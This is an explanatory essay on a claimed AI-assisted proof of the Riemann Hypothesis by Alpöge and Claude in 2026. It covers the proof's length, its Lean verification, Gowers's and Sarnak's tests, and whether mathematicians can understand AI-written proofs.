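Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that one of Claude's contributions was to suggest the length of a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. The article also reports that Alpöge admitted to a limited understanding of some of the automorphic forms involved.

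Other mathematicians had the same difficulty to a greater degree. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected their first reactions. On a first look, Tao thought the proof drew on much of the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures connecting number theory with automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A person can learn any one of these subjects, but hardly anyone knows all of them, which is the burden of knowledge Jones described.

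The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times). Conrad had complained about the release of a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari replied with an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library that contains every possible book. Calegari said Alpöge had taken the book containing the proof off the shelf, and "Now the work on RH can begin" (Hindustan Times). The image fits the gap between having a proof and understanding it, but it makes the search sound too much like luck. Finding a particular book in such a library requires some idea of where to look, which Alpöge had because he had chosen the approach.

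### The 250,000 pages

In his announcement, Alpöge said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 500 words a page and 238 words a minute, just reading the words would take

250,000 × 500 ÷ 238 ≈ 525,000 minutes, or about 8,750 hours.

That is a little over three and a half years of reading at 8 hours a day, 300 days a year. At one page a day, it would take more than 830 years.

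Three days later, Alpöge said that the page count had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that he hadn't wanted "any slop writeup attached to this problem" and couldn't write anything readable himself. The page count, which had done the most to make the proof sound hopeless, is therefore not evidence of how long an explanation would have to be.

Sernau and his colleagues soon cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, and Rubinstein finished checking the shorter version by computer the day after they posted it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) counts it as an advantage that people and AI systems can cut and rearrange such a proof without first understanding all of it, because software can check after every change that the proof still holds. For the same reason, a shorter version doesn't show that anyone has understood the proof.

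Line counts are also a poor guide to the length of a readable proof. Mathematicians call the ratio between the length of a formal proof and that of the human version the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity (2026)). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has about 3,700 lines of Lean for each page of the paper. At that rate, the three versions of the Riemann code would correspond to very different papers:

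| Version of the Riemann code | Lines | Pages at the Navier–Stokes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17 million | about 4,600 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 81 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 20 |

All three prove the same theorems, so the rate can't be right for all of them. Rubinstein's guide had already reached 265 pages with important steps missing.

By the end of November, nobody had published a complete explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, expected the translation to take a while, and Scott Aaronson thought extracting the ideas would take years.

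### A human proof of the same hypothesis

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same generalised hypothesis without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

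Masullo released his incomplete draft earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished paper. But it shows that people can also write arguments that take experts months to read, and writing it for human readers did not make it correct. In contrast, computers could confirm Alpöge's code within a day, but nobody could explain it.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced two more results, showing that solutions can blow up without any outside force in the Navier–Stokes equations and in the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Tao ranked all three proofs by how well digested they were. He put the Euler proof first because people could read it, the Navier–Stokes proof second because it was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof last. This order had little to do with certainty, since several independent programs had already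 checked the Riemann proof, while part of the Navier–Stokes proof depended on a numerical calculation that the pair had not yet released.

### Gowers's test and Sarnak's test

In August, Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes in mathematics so far had mostly been counterexamples, which machines found by trying approaches that people would have thought unpromising. He proposed a higher standard, quoted by Gamburd, under which an AI system would have to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising "but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

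The Navier–Stokes proof fits Gowers's description of the earlier successes better than it first appears to, because a flow that blows up is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth. The idea of repairing a collapsing flow with ripples may well come to seem natural, though specialists will disagree about how new it is. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better subject for the test because it is a statement about infinitely many zeros of a function, which no single example could prove. But Gowers's test depends on hindsight, which mathematicians can't have until somebody explains the proof.

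Peter Sarnak's *AlphaZero Test* asks whether an AI system can do without human theories. A prover would get no outside data and no existing mathematics beyond an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, and would have to decide whether it is true. The conjecture concerns the numbers that appear when someone multiplies out

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… = q − 24q² + 252q³ − …

It says that for every prime p, the number in front of qᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the limits are about −90.5 and 90.5, and the number is −24. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s using a large body of algebraic geometry that others had built over decades.

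Sarnak predicts that the prover would fail, because such proofs depend on theories, which mathematicians also need to understand proofs and explain them to one another. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes his test as a way to turn a broad disagreement into a limited experiment. Neither of the year's two main proofs tests his prediction, because OpenAI's agents could draw on the published work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and others, and Alpöge and Claude drew on decades of number theory.

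The test doesn't directly measure whether people can understand a proof. Chess grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero, which learned without human games, while a proof that uses only human theories might combine so many of them that nobody can follow it. Still, the proofs of 2026 should be easier to understand than some later ones, because they consist largely of concepts that mathematicians already have.

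### Unreadable or only unedited?

These proofs might be hard to understand because of the kind of reasoning they use, or because nobody has edited them yet. The evidence clearly favours the second explanation for the Navier–Stokes proof. In September, nobody was known to have read the 166-page paper. By November, mathematicians had explained its main ideas, simplified parts of it and proved something new about flows like the one it describes.

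The first version of the Riemann proof was long mostly because it needed editing, and the extra length was gone within five days. It is unclear whether the remaining ideas are hard to understand in some deeper way. Nobody has explained them after nine days, but that is almost no evidence either way, because mathematicians often need years to absorb a major proof by a human colleague.

The AI-written proofs that people have understood so far may also be the easy ones. Experts begin with famous results in fields they know, so a proof that used unfamiliar concepts would be among the last they explained. Their success with the Navier–Stokes proof is therefore only weak evidence that people can understand AI-written proofs in general.

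Gamburd has another reason to expect unreadable proofs. AI companies train their models on the proof checker's verdict, which doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the argument. This explains why the first versions are so messy, but they need not stay that way. A developer can also reward a model for shortening a proof while keeping it correct, or for writing solutions that a weaker model can check, as Kirchner and colleagues did with school arithmetic. However, neither goal is the same as helping people understand, and Tao's point about fuzzy targets applies here.

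The number of proofs may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of any one of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. If a specialist needed a month to digest each paper, which is only a guess, one person would need 60 years to get through them all. A few hundred mathematicians could share the work and finish within months if they were willing. But Tao expects people to read mainly the results that they can use or that come with a good story, so many of the papers may go unread even if all of them are readable.

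Gamburd compares a proof that nobody has read to a promissory note, which anyone with the right training could still redeem, and a proof that nobody can read to an article of faith. Mathematicians will find out which kind the Riemann proof is only by trying to read it. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary and has said that the hypothesis "should be easy" once people find the right way to look at it (Hindustan Times). If he is right, mathematicians will keep shortening the proof until it fits into a graduate course.
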